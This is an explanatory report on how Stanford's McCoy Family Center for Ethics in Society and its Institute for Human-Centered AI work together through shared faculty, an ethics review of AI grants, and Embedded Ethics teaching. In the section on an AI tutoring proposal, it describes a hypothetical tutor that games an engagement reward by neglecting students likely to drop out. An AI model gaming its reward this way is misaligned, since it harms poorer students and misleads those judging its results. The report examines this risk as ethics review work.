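# How Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and its Institute for Human-Centered AI work together

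## What are the two organizations, and which people link them?

The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society (the McCoy Center) is Stanford University's center for research and teaching in ethics. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is the university's main institute for artificial intelligence. They are separate organizations with their own directors, but they share some faculty, and two programs in particular link them. Embedded Ethics puts ethics lectures and assignments into Stanford's core computer science courses. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a review by a faculty panel that researchers must complete before HAI releases grant money. Both programs got early support from the Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub (EST Hub), a temporary university initiative whose work now continues at the McCoy Center.

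Almost everything public about the two organizations comes from Stanford's own web pages and news office. These sources are good enough for job titles and dates, as long as one checks for outdated biographies, but they are much weaker evidence of how well anything works.

### The McCoy Center

The oldest part of the Center is an undergraduate honors program, in which students combine moral and political philosophy with a major of their choice. It started in 1986 under a steering committee that included the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, according to Fundit's *McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society*, a directory entry from outside Stanford. The Center opened in 2003 under the law professor Deborah Rhode. In 2008 the alumnus Bowen McCoy and his wife Barbara gave it $5 million, and the Center took the family's name. The McCoys had already endowed the honors program,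 which moved into the Center.

Most of this history comes from *The Rewards of Teaching Ethics* (2010), Stanford Magazine's profile of the philosopher Debra Satz, who became the Center's director in 2008. When it was published, the political scientist Rob Reich was running the honors program, which he had taken over from Satz. Satz and Reich, two of the people who later connected the Center to HAI, were therefore already colleagues there about a decade before HAI opened.

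The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society is part of the School of Humanities and Sciences, according to its website, though its offices are in the law school's Crown Building. Technology is only part of its work. It still runs the honors program, minors in ethics and in ethics and technology, fellowships for postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, three endowed lecture series, and humanities courses for women at a residential drug treatment center in Redwood City.

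Leif Wenar, a political and moral philosopher who holds the Olive H. Palmer chair in the humanities, is the faculty director of the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The Center's page *Leif Wenar* listed him in that role as of May 2026, and the Center's list of directors, which shows chairs without names, has the Palmer chair at the top. Anne Newman is the executive director and also directs Embedded Ethics.

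In *World-First Ethics*, Chillmon's interview with him at the start of his directorship, Wenar named three subjects that would define much of the Center's work: artificial intelligence, climate change and political polarization. To show what an ethicist adds, he described a chemist designing a better test for toxic materials. The ethicist asks what else the test could do, and whether terrorists could use it to find more harmful materials. "Ethics is definitely not telling people what to think," Wenar said. In 2010, Satz had similarly described the Center's teaching as exposing students to several moral systems and helping them find their own answers. This fairly modest view of what ethicists are for carried over into the technology programs, which aim to get engineers to ask questions about their own work.

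### HAI

HAI launched in March 2019. Its founders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning and the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy. Stanford presented it as the first initiative from a long-range planning process begun in 2017. HAI draws on faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools, while the McCoy Center is part of one. It gives research grants, funds fellowships, hires faculty, runs a course on AI for congressional staff and other policymakers, and publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. It also has research centers on subjects such as the digital economy and foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications).

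On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, a separate initiative that the statistician Emmanuel Candès had launched and led. The economist Guido Imbens had more recently been its faculty director. The combined institute kept the HAI name, and Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, called it "the front door for AI at Stanford." According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, a corporate affiliates program and a record of $60 million in grants since its founding. Stanford Data Science brought a fellowship program for young researchers and Marlowe, a high-performance computing cluster.

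Landay continues as HAI's director, with Russell Wald as executive director. Li keeps the title of founding director and, with the merger, became co-chair of HAI's advisory council alongside former Stanford president John Hennessy. She also became Levin's special advisor on AI, a university post rather than an HAI one. Candès joined HAI as an associate director in charge of computing resources. The merger announcement included no change to HAI's arrangements with the McCoy Center.

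HAI funds research, and the McCoy Center has ethicists and long experience in teaching ethics. A review of grant proposals needs both the funding and the ethics expertise.

### The EST Hub and what became of it

The Hub and HAI come from the same university plan. In 2019 Stanford's leaders presented ten areas of activity to the faculty, after two years of work that had started with 2,808 submitted ideas. Stanford University's *Stanford leaders present plan for implementing the university's long-range vision* put HAI in an area on the digital future with the data science initiative, which it merged with seven years later. The plan put the Hub in a different area, on "the changing human experience," with a public humanities program and an arts incubator. Satz, by then dean of the School of Humanities and Sciences, presented both areas.

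Reich and Margaret Levi, another political scientist, led the Hub from its launch in 2020. Reich then directed the McCoy Center, and Levi directed Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Satz said in Stanford University's *Ethics, Society and Technology Hub embeds ethics in teaching and research* (2020) that the university created the Hub because its outstanding ethicists and social scientists "haven't been well integrated" into teaching and research on technology. Stanford planned for the Hub to last three to five years, after which existing institutes and centers would take over its activities. Levi described the aim as "culture change" that would outlast the Hub.

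In practice the Hub mostly provided small grants and staff time. By September 2020 it had funded six new or revised courses, including one on race in science and engineering and a set of role-playing workshops for engineers. It had also funded student projects (a magazine, a film, a student group) and quick studies of technology in the pandemic, including one on Zoom fatigue. Two early projects involved HAI directly. The Hub, HAI and the computer science department had begun work with a postdoctoral fellow on what became Embedded Ethics. A Hub grant was also helping to support an ethics review board for technology research. HAI was helping to design the board, which became the ESR.

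Stanford University's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation*, a brochure from June 2023, describes the Hub as still active in its fourth year. The Hub's programs included Embedded Ethics, the ESR, paid summer fellowships for undergraduates, and a "Faculty College" in which small teams of professors developed new courses. The McCoy Center later took over the work and now runs it as the Ethics, Society, and Technology Initiatives (EST Initiatives). The exact date of the handover is unclear, as is whether it happened by 2025, as Stanford had scheduled.

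There was a good deal of continuity because the McCoy Center had always managed the Hub jointly with another Stanford center. Ashlyn Jaeger, for example, joined the McCoy Center in 2020 as the Hub's program manager and now directs the EST Initiatives, according to the Center's profile *Ashlyn Jaeger*.

The Initiatives' activities are similar to the Hub's but focus more on jobs. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics, Society, & Technology Initiatives* divides them into student opportunities, career pathways, education programs and research support. The career work aims to influence both how many graduates want to work in technology ethics and policy and the demand for them. Nineteen students from computer science, political science, philosophy and several other majors currently hold the Initiatives' Tech Ethics and Policy Fellowships.

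### Rob Reich's posts

Reich is the clearest link between the two organizations. His titles have changed often enough that undated descriptions of him are unreliable. Most of the dates below come from his curriculum vitae, which he last revised in January (Reich, 2026).

| Years | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Faculty director | McCoy Center |
| 2018–2023 | Associate director | HAI |
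| From 2020 | Co-leader, with Levi | EST Hub |
| From November 2023 | Senior fellow | HAI |
| 2024–2025 | Senior advisor, on full-time leave from Stanford | US AI Safety Institute |
| From 2026 | Associate director, for the second time | HAI |
| Current | Faculty director of the EST Initiatives | McCoy Center |

The HAI post starts in 2018, before HAI's public launch, presumably because the founders chose their team while they were still planning the institute. Reich already gave the institute's name as "Human-Centered AI and Data Science" in January 2026, four months before Stanford announced the merger under the shorter name, so the merger was evidently well advanced by January.

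An associate director at HAI is a professor who helps run the institute alongside a regular faculty job. Stanford HAI (2023) says associate directors help manage the institute's strategic direction, lead its events, and give time to journalists and policymakers. Reich stepped down from the role in November 2023, along with the literary scholar Michele Elam and the law professor Daniel Ho. All three became senior fellows, and their replacements were to serve for three years. HAI credited Reich with helping to develop Embedded Ethics and with pressing for a code of conduct for AI developers.

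After a sabbatical in the 2023–24 academic year, Reich became a senior advisor at the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up to develop ways to test advanced AI models. The institute had no regulatory powers. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), Reich described his job as bringing nonprofits, universities and professional associations into the institute's work, so that the government would hear from more than the companies building the models. A Stanford program for faculty in public service helped pay for his leave.

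In his current HAI post, Reich is one voice among many. Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page lists twelve faculty associate directors, and three more professors have the title elsewhere on the page. The twelve come from fields as varied as statistics, law, medicine, aeronautics, music and astrophysics. They include Ho, who stepped down with Reich in 2023 and has also returned. Reich is the only one of the twelve whose chair has "ethics" in its title: the "social ethics of science and technology."

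The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's staff list, *People*, names Rob Reich as faculty director of the EST Initiatives. Stanford HAI's biography, *Rob Reich*, also says he leads the McCoy Center's ethics and technology initiatives, but it would be doubtful evidence on its own because its text is older than its heading. The heading gives his current title, while the text calls him only a senior fellow and says he still co-directs Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, a post that ended in 2025.

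Reich therefore now holds a formal post in both organizations and helps direct each. Until November 2023 the overlap was closer, because he directed the whole McCoy Center while helping to direct HAI. The Hub, Embedded Ethics and the ESR all started in those years. His double appointment probably helped, but the university was also promoting this kind of work through its long-range plan, and several other people did much of the work.

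### The other shared faculty

Four other professors are often mentioned in connection with both organizations, but none has a double post like Reich's among the positions the organizations list.

Debra Satz's formal ties are to the McCoy Center. She directed it from 2008, and as dean she now heads the school that contains it. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Faculty* also lists the dean as a member of the Center's advisory council. HAI does not list Satz among its directors or associate directors. She is connected to HAI through the 2019 planning and her public support for the Hub.

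Margaret Levi, an emerita professor, is also on the Center's advisory council and co-directs the ESR, a shared program that reviews HAI's grant proposals. Co-directing the ESR brings her into regular contact with HAI, but she is not one of HAI's directors or associate directors either.

Michael Bernstein, a professor of computer science, holds his formal post at HAI, where he is a senior fellow. His work with the McCoy Center has included a 2022–23 research project on how software teams can specify ethical and representative data for machine learning. Hari Subramonyam, who works in education and at HAI, led the project, and Bernstein collaborated with two researchers from the Center, Diana Acosta Navas and Katie Creel, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Past Collaborative Research & Projects*. A project like this ends after a year or so and leaves no lasting tie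 between the organizations, but people in the two places do get to know each other's work.

Mehran Sahami, also a computer scientist, links the two organizations mainly through teaching. He taught a course on computers, ethics and public policy with Reich and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, in which students write code, policy papers and philosophy papers. The three also wrote the book *System Error* (2021). As chair of the computer science department, Sahami sits on the Center's advisory council. The department is the third partner in Embedded Ethics, and the program runs in its courses, so his council seat may matter more in practice than a title at HAI would.

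People who are not professors do much of the routine work. Betsy Rajala, who is on the McCoy Center's staff, is the program director of the ESR, the review that HAI's grant applicants go through. Newman, who directs Embedded Ethics, is also on the center's staff.

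## How does the ethics review of HAI grants work, and what has it changed?

American universities already check the ethics of research through institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that protect the people who take part in studies. Most AI research never goes to an IRB because the federal regulations for IRBs, known as the Common Rule, apply to research on human subjects, and Stanford's IRB, like many others, does not put studies of algorithms in that category. Even when a project has participants, under the Common Rule IRBs should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." An IRB can therefore ask whether the volunteers testing a sensor agreed to share their data, but not what employers might later do with the sensor.

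The ESR's organizers designed it to cover those later effects. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain that they tied it to grant money because most researchers need funding and apply for it while they can still change their plans. Checklists and drop-in advice reach only the researchers who already care about ethics. Some AI conferences require authors to discuss ethics in their papers, but by then the authors have chosen their data and built their models. The organizers drew on a similarly broad review that Microsoft's research division had run since 2013.

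A project with human participants may have to go through both reviews, which differ in more than subject.

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People taking part in the study | Society, groups within it, and other parts of the world |
| When the harm would happen | During the research | Afterwards, for example once a company sells the technology |
| What has to wait for it | Collecting data and paying participants | Release of the grant |
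| Source of its authority | Federal regulations | An agreement with the funder |
| Later checks | Approval expires, and changes to the design need an amendment | A yearly look at the project through its grant report, as first planned |

### Who set it up

Bernstein traces the idea to an email from Satz about an unsuccessful grant application they had worked on together. Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein turned the remark into a plan for a review linked to funding, found that Levi had similar aims in the social sciences, and pitched the plan to HAI with Levi. HAI's leaders introduced them to David Magnus, a professor of biomedical ethics with long experience of ethics review. Landay, then an associate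 director of HAI, agreed at once. He said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that HAI had always wanted researchers to think about social effects early, but could only tell them it was important.

The EST Hub grant was one of several sources of money for the board. The Public Interest Technology University Network also gave a grant to create it, according to *Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Satz, Bernstein and Levi, 2021). HAI contributed too, so it was helping to pay for a review of its own grants.

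Levi's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences ran the review day to day. Rajala, the center's program director, and Quinn Waeiss, a consultant, did much of the work. By November 2024 the review had moved to the McCoy Center.

### From statement to recommendation

Applicants start the process by writing a one-page statement. In the first round, when the ESR was still called the Ethics Review Board, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* told applicants to divide the page into two parts. The first part described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it that might be especially vulnerable, and to the rest of the world. The second set out principles that anyone in the applicants' field should follow to reduce those risks, and showed how their own design followed them. A team building a healthcare algorithm might name racial bias as a risk, propose that researchers audit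 all such algorithms for it, and explain how it would collect the data for its own audit.

The organizers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Of the 35 statements for small grants in the first year, 14 discussed matters for the IRB, such as participants' consent. Stanford Ethics and Society Review later told applicants to leave those matters out, in its instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*. Applicants also got a list of common risks, each with a sample principle and a sample commitment. For technology that authoritarian governments or employers might use for surveillance, one suggested commitment was to keep all the data on the user's own device.

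HAI then judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from its broad field and another with a different perspective, so a medical project might get a doctor and a sociologist. Each panelist scores their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments on the risks, the principles and the design. The researchers see the comments but never the scores, which the chairs use to choose projects for the panel to discuss in a meeting.

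After the meeting, the panel clears some projects immediately, usually those with low scores, and asks the other teams for a written response. The first comments are anonymous because panelists may be reviewing their own colleagues. From then on, one of the faculty chairs deals with the team. The chair takes the response back to the panelists and drafts a reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until they agree. This takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation.

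The ESR can hold up a grant and advise against it, but HAI makes the final decision. If a team and the panel cannot agree, the case goes to HAI's executive leadership. The ESR's influence comes mostly from its timing, because researchers who are close to winning the money have good reason to cooperate.

### The AI tutoring proposal

One of the large grants in the first year went to six professors of computer science, education and psychology who planned to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. Bernstein and colleagues describe the panel's three questions and how the team answered them.

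The team had written that its tools would multiply what teachers could do, and would teach alone only where no human was available. The panel first asked what in the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. The researchers cited work that put teaching among the jobs least likely to be lost to AI, and committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student.

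The panel also asked which students the data would represent and how the team would recruit them. In response, a team member who specializes in inclusive education for marginalized groups took charge of this work, and the team promised to test whether the system worked for students from different backgrounds.

The hardest question was whether the tutor would learn to favor some students over others. If its designers reward it for keeping students engaged over a long period, the easiest way to succeed may be to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out, who are more often poor. The tutor would then score well while widening the gap between students. The team replied that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and promised to consult experts on fairness in education.

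The panel accepted all three answers, though they are not equally strong. Anyone can check whether a tutor is designed for use with a teacher in the room, but it is much harder to hold a team to a promise to study a problem and consult experts. That promise may still have been the only honest answer here, since nobody yet had a solution.

Other reviews changed the projects less. A team using satellite data for environmental research argued that authoritarian governments already had better data for surveillance. Panelists objected that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply. Another team was developing a sensor for stress at work. The panel asked how the design would guard against oppressive employers, and the researchers mainly described how they would protect their data. They eventually committed to explaining the design's privacy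 features in every paper from the project.

### What the first-year study found

The pilot began in spring 2020 and covered 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and three of these projects went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals.

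Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by both results.

The 58 percent is 15 of 26 answers, and five of the 15 only "somewhat" agreed. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. Among researchers whom the panel had asked to revise, the figure was 67 percent, or four of six people. The survey left out the six large projects, all of which had to revise, so it missed the teams that probably had the most contact with the panel. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, later reported the 67 percent as if it described all 16 projects that had to revise.

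The interviews are more informative. Interviewers from outside the ESR's and HAI's faculty spoke to 16 researchers in the winter of 2020–21. Four could name a concrete change they had made, two of them significant. One had rethought the main research question. Six more expected the review to affect their work, but it was too early to say how. Five did not think it had changed their design, and one had already collected the data the panel asked about. So a quarter of the researchers could name a definite change within months of the review, which is a good result for a one-page statement but more modest than "over half."

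In one example from HAI's own account, the engineer Sarah Billington was planning buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adapt to them. Privacy was already part of the plan, but the reviewers asked what would happen if a future employer in the building used the sensors to monitor staff. Her team had not fully considered this. The team began looking at new ways to anonymize the data and expanded its research into how people want their information used.

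The study has other weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. They did not measure what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and the results are self-reported. A few applicants had chosen the grant program because it included the review, and they were probably more receptive than most. The authors also run the ESR, though Satz, who as dean supervised some of the researchers and panelists, stayed out of the data analysis. Respondents also had their own reasons to like the process, since 73 percent thought it made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

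### Is it a formality?

The panel supported every proposal it saw, which could suggest that it is there for show. Some of the people involved also had doubts. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects, and an engineer who went through repeated rounds said the last one felt like "busy work," with questions that were never going to change the design. Bernstein and colleagues themselves warn that too light a review would turn the process into "ethics washing," a display of concern that changes nothing.

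They answer that the ESR exists to improve projects and would recommend against one only after long discussion had failed. This is a convincing explanation of the rejection count. IRBs rarely reject anything either. HAI had already removed the proposals it did not want, and teams about to receive money will usually agree to some changes in order to pass, so their projects are not counted as rejections.

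A better reason for doubt is that the panel raised ethical issues the researchers had not mentioned on 18 of the 25 projects that passed straight away. The teams received these comments but did not have to answer them. Across all 35 seed projects, panelists suggested ways to reduce a risk on only six and a possible collaborator on two. One medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. For most seed projects, then, the compulsory part of the review is writing the page, and the panel's response is closer to advice.

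Most of the researchers favored giving the ESR more power. In the survey, 20 of 26 agreed that it should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and only one disagreed. Some engineers were warier in interviews. One feared that HAI would start to trade scientific merit against social good when choosing projects, and another thought that worrying technologies were coming anyway and so needed more study. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB gets into serious trouble if it approves harmful experiments. The ESR faces no such consequences, so the researcher was unsure how much authority it should have.

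The organizers say the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for funding elsewhere. They hope many funders will adopt the same requirement, but concede that they would then have to reconsider the question.

### Since the pilot

The fullest later account is a November 2024 submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science, which had asked how it should handle the ethical risks of research. Seven people from the ESR, including all four founders, wrote the submission, and Stanford HAI (2024) published it. By then the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. In 2026, HAI reported $60 million in grants over its whole history, so the ESR's larger total may include money from other programs or count what teams requested rather than what they received.

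According to the submission, bias was an issue in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent, loss of privacy in 45 percent and errors by the AI tool in 34 percent.

One project from these years led the ESR to begin developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers wanted to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, and while writing their statement they realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. Wenar's example of the chemist and the terrorists is almost the same case,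 and he may have had this project in mind, since he sat on the ESR panel in 2021–22.

According to the submission, if no feasible safeguard is good enough, the ESR tells the team why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and then informs the funder. The submission does not say whether this has ever happened. It also does not recommend that the NSF copy Stanford's separate panel, and suggests that adding a reviewer or two to the NSF's existing panels might take less time.

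Time has always been the main obstacle to expanding the review. Magnus said in 2021 that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that if staff or postdoctoral researchers sorted the proposals first, faculty would need to read only about half. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for work on the expansion, according to CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022). The Stanford Daily reported that researchers outside the grant process had begun asking the ESR to look at their projects. Stanford University said in its 2023 brochure that other Stanford programs were exploring the review, that several large technology companies were using it as a model, and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning from it. The brochure is promotional and does not name the companies, so it is better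 evidence of interest than of adoption.

The requirement still applies at HAI, at least for seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Applicants had to use the third page of their proposal for an ESR statement, and the ESR's recommendation was one of the selection criteria, as it had been in 2024 and 2025. Rajala was the contact for questions about the ESR.

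It is less clear whether the ESR still applies to the large grants, where every first-year project had to revise. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, does not mention the ESR in its instructions for the opening letter or in its selection criteria, but HAI sets out the requirements for full proposals separately.

Follow-up may be the weakest part of the process. The founders planned to check each year whether a project had changed in ways that required another conversation. Winners of the 2026 seed grants must send HAI a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but HAI's list of what to include does not mention the commitments they made to the ESR.

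## What do the two organizations teach and host together?

Their main joint program is Embedded Ethics, which they have run with Stanford's Computer Science Department since fall 2020. Postdoctoral fellows write the program's ethics modules. Every year, thousands of undergraduates take courses that include these modules, and many of them major in subjects other than computer science.

Reich and Sahami are the faculty leads and Newman directs the program from the Center, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Embedded Ethics*. The fellows are part of the Center's wider group of postdocs and develop and teach each module with computer science faculty and graduate students. So the Center does most of the organizing, and the computer science department provides the classrooms. HAI's part is harder to see from outside, but it seems to be mainly a share in the fellowships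 and help with finding money.

### Where the idea came from

Stanford first offered a computer ethics course in 1989, and Reich, Sahami and Weinstein added their course on ethics, policy and technology in about 2017. Their course still runs, with Reich and Sahami's *CS182* as the syllabus for winter 2025–26. But a separate course reaches only the students who sign up for it. Sahami wanted ethics to come up repeatedly during the degree, "rather than just being addressed on the side or after the fact," as he said in Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020).

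The model was a Harvard program, Embedded EthiCS, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons launched in 2017. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics stopped thinking about it as soon as they had a technical design task. The program was meant to make ethical thinking a habit. In each course, the professor and a philosopher pick a topic that raises an ethical problem. The philosopher then teaches one or two sessions on it and sets an assignment. Grosz and colleagues advise that the assignment should count toward the grade, however little, and that the professor should attend the sessions. They tried this approach in 14 courses over three semesters.

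Stanford started smaller, with one class in fall 2020 and two each in the winter and spring quarters. Its first fellow was Kathleen Creel, a former software engineer with a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. By the time she left in 2022, she had worked on nine courses, according to Stanford Engineering's *A new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*.

### A module on rising seas

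The program publishes its materials. One module was for CS221, a course on the principles of AI, and dealt with Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of decisions made in steps. At each step the decision-maker chooses an action, the situation changes with known probabilities, and there may be a reward. Solving the model means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average.

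For most of the Stanford CS221 assignment, students practiced the technique on a version of blackjack. In the last problem, they applied it to a coastal city facing a rising sea. Every ten years, the city either spends $2 million to raise its defenses by three units or waits and adds $2 million to its budget. Meanwhile, the sea rises by 1, 2 or 3 centimeters, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. If the water gets above the defenses, the city floods and the simulation ends with a large penalty. If the city lasts until the final year, its reward is the money it has left.

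Students first compared the best plans for Los Angeles over 40-year and 100-year periods. The sea can rise by at most 12 centimeters in 40 years and 30 in 100, so a city that plans only 40 years ahead has less reason to build. The ethical question was how much people today should pay to protect people not yet born. Students read several positions on this and wrote two or three sentences recommending a policy for the next 50 years. For full credit, they had to name the ethical argument they used.

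They then turned to Tampa, Florida, where hurricanes add to the danger, and compared two models that differed in a single number. One discounted future rewards, giving them less weight than present ones, and the other weighted both equally. According to the program's curriculum site, Stanford Embedded Ethics, a city that gives the future more weight invests more now.

This is a good match of ethics and mathematics, because a person, not the algorithm, has to choose the time horizon and the discount before the computer can find the "best" plan. The ethical part was small, though, and the most practical lesson was in an optional question worth no points, where students could see what happens when a city underestimates the cost of a flood a thousandfold. The model also fit Tampa poorly. Students learned that the sea there might rise by as much as 200 centimeters in a century, but in the model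 it could never rise by more than 30.

The content changes from year to year. By autumn 2025, the equivalent Stanford CS221 assignment was about "safe exploration," or keeping a system from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. Students put a speed limit on a simulated car learning to climb a hill. They then designed two ways for self-driving cars to learn on residential streets and wrote a sentence or two on how each could cause or reduce harm.

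The curriculum site now covers twelve courses. In a course on algorithms, Creel and the professor, Aviad Rubinstein, had students choose warehouse locations for a delivery company. Choices based only on cost, existing demand and efficient routes left historically redlined Black neighborhoods without one-day delivery, so students had to write a second algorithm that also made coverage more even. In *Welcome to Embedded Ethics!*, a 2026 lecture for the same course, Shin and Nordberg discussed a Los Angeles County system that scores homeless people from 1 to 17 for vulnerability and uses the scores to assign housing. They asked which problem the system was solving, since people disagree about whether homelessness comes from a housing shortage, a lack of mental health treatment or something else. A pair of lectures on reinforcement learning covers whether an AI system should follow its user's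 intentions, preferences or best interests, or do what is morally right.

### The fellows

The fellowships last two years, and most of the known fellows have had a formal connection to HAI.

| Fellow | Started | Partners named | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Creel | 2020 | McCoy Center, HAI | Ethics of machine learning |
| Daniel Webber | Before 2025 | McCoy Center | How law and custom shape moral duties |
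| Veronica Rivera | Before 2025 | HAI, McCoy Center | Digital safety |
| Benjamin Xie | Before 2025 | HAI, Computer Science | Ethical AI design |
| Jennifer Chien | 2025 | HAI, Computer Science | Users' control over AI systems |
| Justin Shin | 2025 | HAI | Mathematics and science in law |
| Milan Mossé | 2026 | HAI, Computer Science | AI and structural injustice |
| Anshul Shah | 2026 | HAI, Computer Science | Computing education |

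The joint post continues. The McCoy Center's *Welcome 2025-2026 Postdoctoral Fellows* introduced Chien and Shin, and its *Welcome 2026-27 Postdoctoral Fellows* introduced Mossé and Shah.

The partners named for a fellow are only a rough guide to the fellow's affiliations. *Ethics on the brain*, Dickinson's Stanford feature on three of the fellows, placed Xie in HAI and the Computer Science Department, while Xie's own biography, Researchr's *Benjamin Xie*, lists HAI and the McCoy Center. The Center announced the four newest fellows as its own, though it named only the outside partners. It is unclear how the three organizations divide the salaries.

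Stanford has also moved away from Harvard's original practice of using philosophers. Chien and Shah both have doctorates in computer science. Mossé has a doctorate in philosophy, but he also has a master's in computer science from Stanford.

Fellows' own research also links the center to HAI. Creel worked with HAI's center on foundation models to study "algorithmic monoculture," the use of the same model by many decision-makers. If most employers screen applicants with similar software, one person may get the same unfair rejection everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Kathleen Creel* (2022), she described working with machine learning researchers and a labor economist, "the kind of project HAI's roof can shelter." In closely related work, Mossé plans to design tests for whether language models that screen résumés discriminate.

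### Who paid for it

An unnamed member of HAI's advisory board funded the launch. In June 2023 Stanford announced a second funder, Project Liberty, a nonprofit that the businessman Frank McCourt had founded two years earlier to promote a fairer internet. Stanford joined the nonprofit's institute as a founding partner, along with Georgetown University and Sciences Po in Paris.

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Joins International Initiative to Strengthen Democracy and Foster Responsible Technology* (2023) does not state the size of the gift, but it lists several purposes. The gift was to expand Embedded Ethics, with the aim of reaching every core course in the computer science major, and to fund new fellowships and a library of case studies at the McCoy Center's EST Hub. It was also to fund research on social media and AI at HAI's Digital Economy Lab and a new program on governing technology at Stanford's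 Cyber Policy Center. The gift thus supported both organizations, though mostly for separate projects.

It is hard to tell how far Embedded Ethics has grown since, because the list of twelve courses and Creel's list of nine cover different kinds of courses. The twelve include game design and product management, which are unlikely to be core courses, and leave out Programming Abstractions, an introductory course that Creel worked on.

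### Does it work?

Stanford does not appear to have published any evaluation of its modules, though it has had fellows, including Xie and Shah, who work on computing education and have the background to do one. For now, the best evidence comes from similar programs elsewhere.

The most detailed study is from Northeastern University, where Creel later took a job. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students in five courses in fall 2021, before and after modules of one or two class sessions. Of 431 students, 189 gave usable answers both times. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The last statement was a check: it concerned the past, so the module should not have changed their answers.

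| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral side of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law allows is morally fine | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need help from experts in other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

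All four attitudes moved in the direction the teachers wanted. But the check moved by 0.08, as much as the second statement and slightly more than the fourth, so those two changes may be noise. The first and third changes remained statistically significant when Kopec and colleagues compared them with the check. The first is the clearest result, though the change was only a third of a point. Many students already held the desired views, which left little room for improvement.

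Students were more positive when asked directly about the module. On average, they agreed that it had helped them notice ethical issues (4.13) and motivated them to address them in their careers (4.03). They did not agree that it had made them better programmers (2.58), so the higher ratings were probably not just politeness.

The study had no comparison group, so something else that semester could have caused the changes. It also measured opinions shortly after the module, not what anyone did later. Kopec and colleagues say their results may not apply to some programs, including Stanford's. Two experienced permanent teachers ran the Northeastern modules, while Stanford relies on postdocs.

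Research at the University of Toronto bears on Stanford's plan to spread ethics over many courses. The Harvard founders had expected repeated modules to have a "compounding effect." Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* by comparing students who had one module in a semester with students who had several. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), the first module reliably helped, but extra ones in the same semester did not make students feel more capable. Scores on interest and confidence fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. This is a reason to repeat the modules, though they seem to restore students' earlier gains rather than add to them.

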